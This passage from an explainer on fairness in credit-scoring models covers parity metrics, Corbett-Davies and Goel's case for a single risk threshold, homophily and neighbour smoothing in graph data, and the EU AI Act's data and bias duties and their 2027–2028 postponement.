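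*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers equalised odds and equal error rates as alternatives to equal approval rates, because a model with perfect predictions meets both even when the base rates differ. An analyst who chooses either standard should not try to reduce the attribute gap to zero, because the model may need part of that gap to predict the labels. But both standards rely on the recorded labels, so they offer no protection when those labels are biased.

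### Critics and defenders

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal approval rates and equal error rates as definitions of fairness. They argue that a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying:

| Chance of repaying | Clients in A | Clients in B | Decision |
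|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 50 | approve |
| 60% | 50 | 50 | approve |
| 20% | 50 | 0 | reject |

The lender approves 50% of A and 100% of B. The equal opportunity difference is 25 points, because the lender rejects everyone with a 20% chance of repaying, including 10 of the 40 people in A who would repay. Yet it has treated everyone with the same chance alike. To approve 50 people in each group, it would have to reject people in B with a 60% chance while approving people in A with the same chance.

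They also argue that hiding group membership can cause harm. Women are less likely to commit a violent crime in future than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Some US states, such as Wisconsin, score women and men separately for this reason. Repairing a data set until nobody can guess people's gender from it would make the scores overstate women's risk again.

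Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument is strongest where the risk estimates are accurate, and they say that biased labels can make the estimates wrong. Lenders have the additional problem that they learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. Using the same cut-off for everyone also does nothing about past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they doubt that the usual parity measures would achieve this.

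Defenders of equal approval rates can reply that the critics' rule also needs an assumption, that the labels reflect the truth. Where the labels come from biased decisions, assuming that the groups are equal may be closer to the truth than trusting the data. Friedler and colleagues prove that, if the groups are assumed to be equal, giving them similar results does prevent discrimination.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply methods that social scientists use to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. From this perspective, the attribute gap is an attempt to measure bias, which nobody can observe directly. They also argue that people who disagree about how to measure fairness often disagree about what fairness is, so a better formula will not settle the dispute.

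*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises its checks on a measure as questions. One is what else the measure captures. An attribute gap can also reflect real differences between groups, chance and the choice of scale. Another is whether the measure covers everything that matters, and an attribute gap leaves out labels, edges and causes.

These are problems of validity, or systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes them from problems of reliability, which are random errors that change a result from one measurement to the next. A larger sample makes an attribute gap more reliable but does not show why the groups differ. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) adds that a measure with poor validity may still work well for another purpose. For example, the attribute gap measures differences between groups well even when it is a poor measure of bias.

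### Is homophily itself a bias?

Sensitive homophily can have harmless causes. People form ties with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who may be mostly from their own group without anyone being excluded. Homophily can also come from exclusion, for example if a professional network does not admit women. As with an attribute gap, the number alone does not show which cause produced it.

Homophily above the level expected by chance is not necessarily bias. Treating it as bias would make random mixing the ideal, but in a network of two equal groups with random mixing, smoothing over neighbours removes the difference in group means even if that difference is real and relevant to the decision. If edges depend only on group, homophily also does not, on average, create a difference in means where there was none.

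In some graphs, such as German Credit, researchers drew the edges between similar records, so counting homophily as a second source of bias would mostly count the same group difference twice.

A stronger objection concerns how a lender uses the edges. Suppose two clients each earn 40 thousand euros and have three neighbours. The first client's neighbours earn 30 thousand each, and the second client's earn 60 thousand each. Averaging each client's income with their neighbours' incomes, all weighted equally, gives smoothed incomes of 32.5 and 55 thousand. If the groups differ in income and people mostly know members of their own group, smoothing will tend to lower the incomes of well-off members of the poorer group, as it does for the first client.

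This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people because of where they live. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could do this by judging applicants by their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. The resemblance is only partial, because smoothing usually keeps part of each person's own record. A lender could also defend using neighbours' records on the ground that they may help to predict repayment. Neither homophily nor the smoothed gap can show whether it is acceptable to judge people by those they know.

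### What EU law requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the companies that develop such systems must:

- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
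- examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable also for the groups on whom the system will be used.

The article does not name a metric or set a limit. A lender could include attribute gaps in its examination, but a large gap would not by itself be a violation, and a gap of zero would not prove compliance. The lender would still have to explain how a difference in the data could harm people.

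The first duty is close to Friedler and colleagues' recommendation to say openly how the data relate to the people they describe. A lender might write: "We record only salaries. People in group A have more income from other work, so the income gap of 15 thousand euros overstates the difference in ability to repay."

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

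The same regulation added Article 4a, which lets organisations use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also protect the data and delete them afterwards. Gender and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so a lender can compare women and men under the ordinary data protection rules.

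European technical standards are supposed to provide more detailed guidance. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of these standards, on quality management.

A draft standard on bias followed in November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Germany's standards organisation DIN, summarises the draft's subject as including bias that is "unwanted" by the system's provider and deployer according to their own specification. A company's description of its system could therefore affect what counts as bias. The draft also covers measures of bias, so the final standard may be more specific than the law.

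*Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies should settle matters of fundamental rights. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are written.
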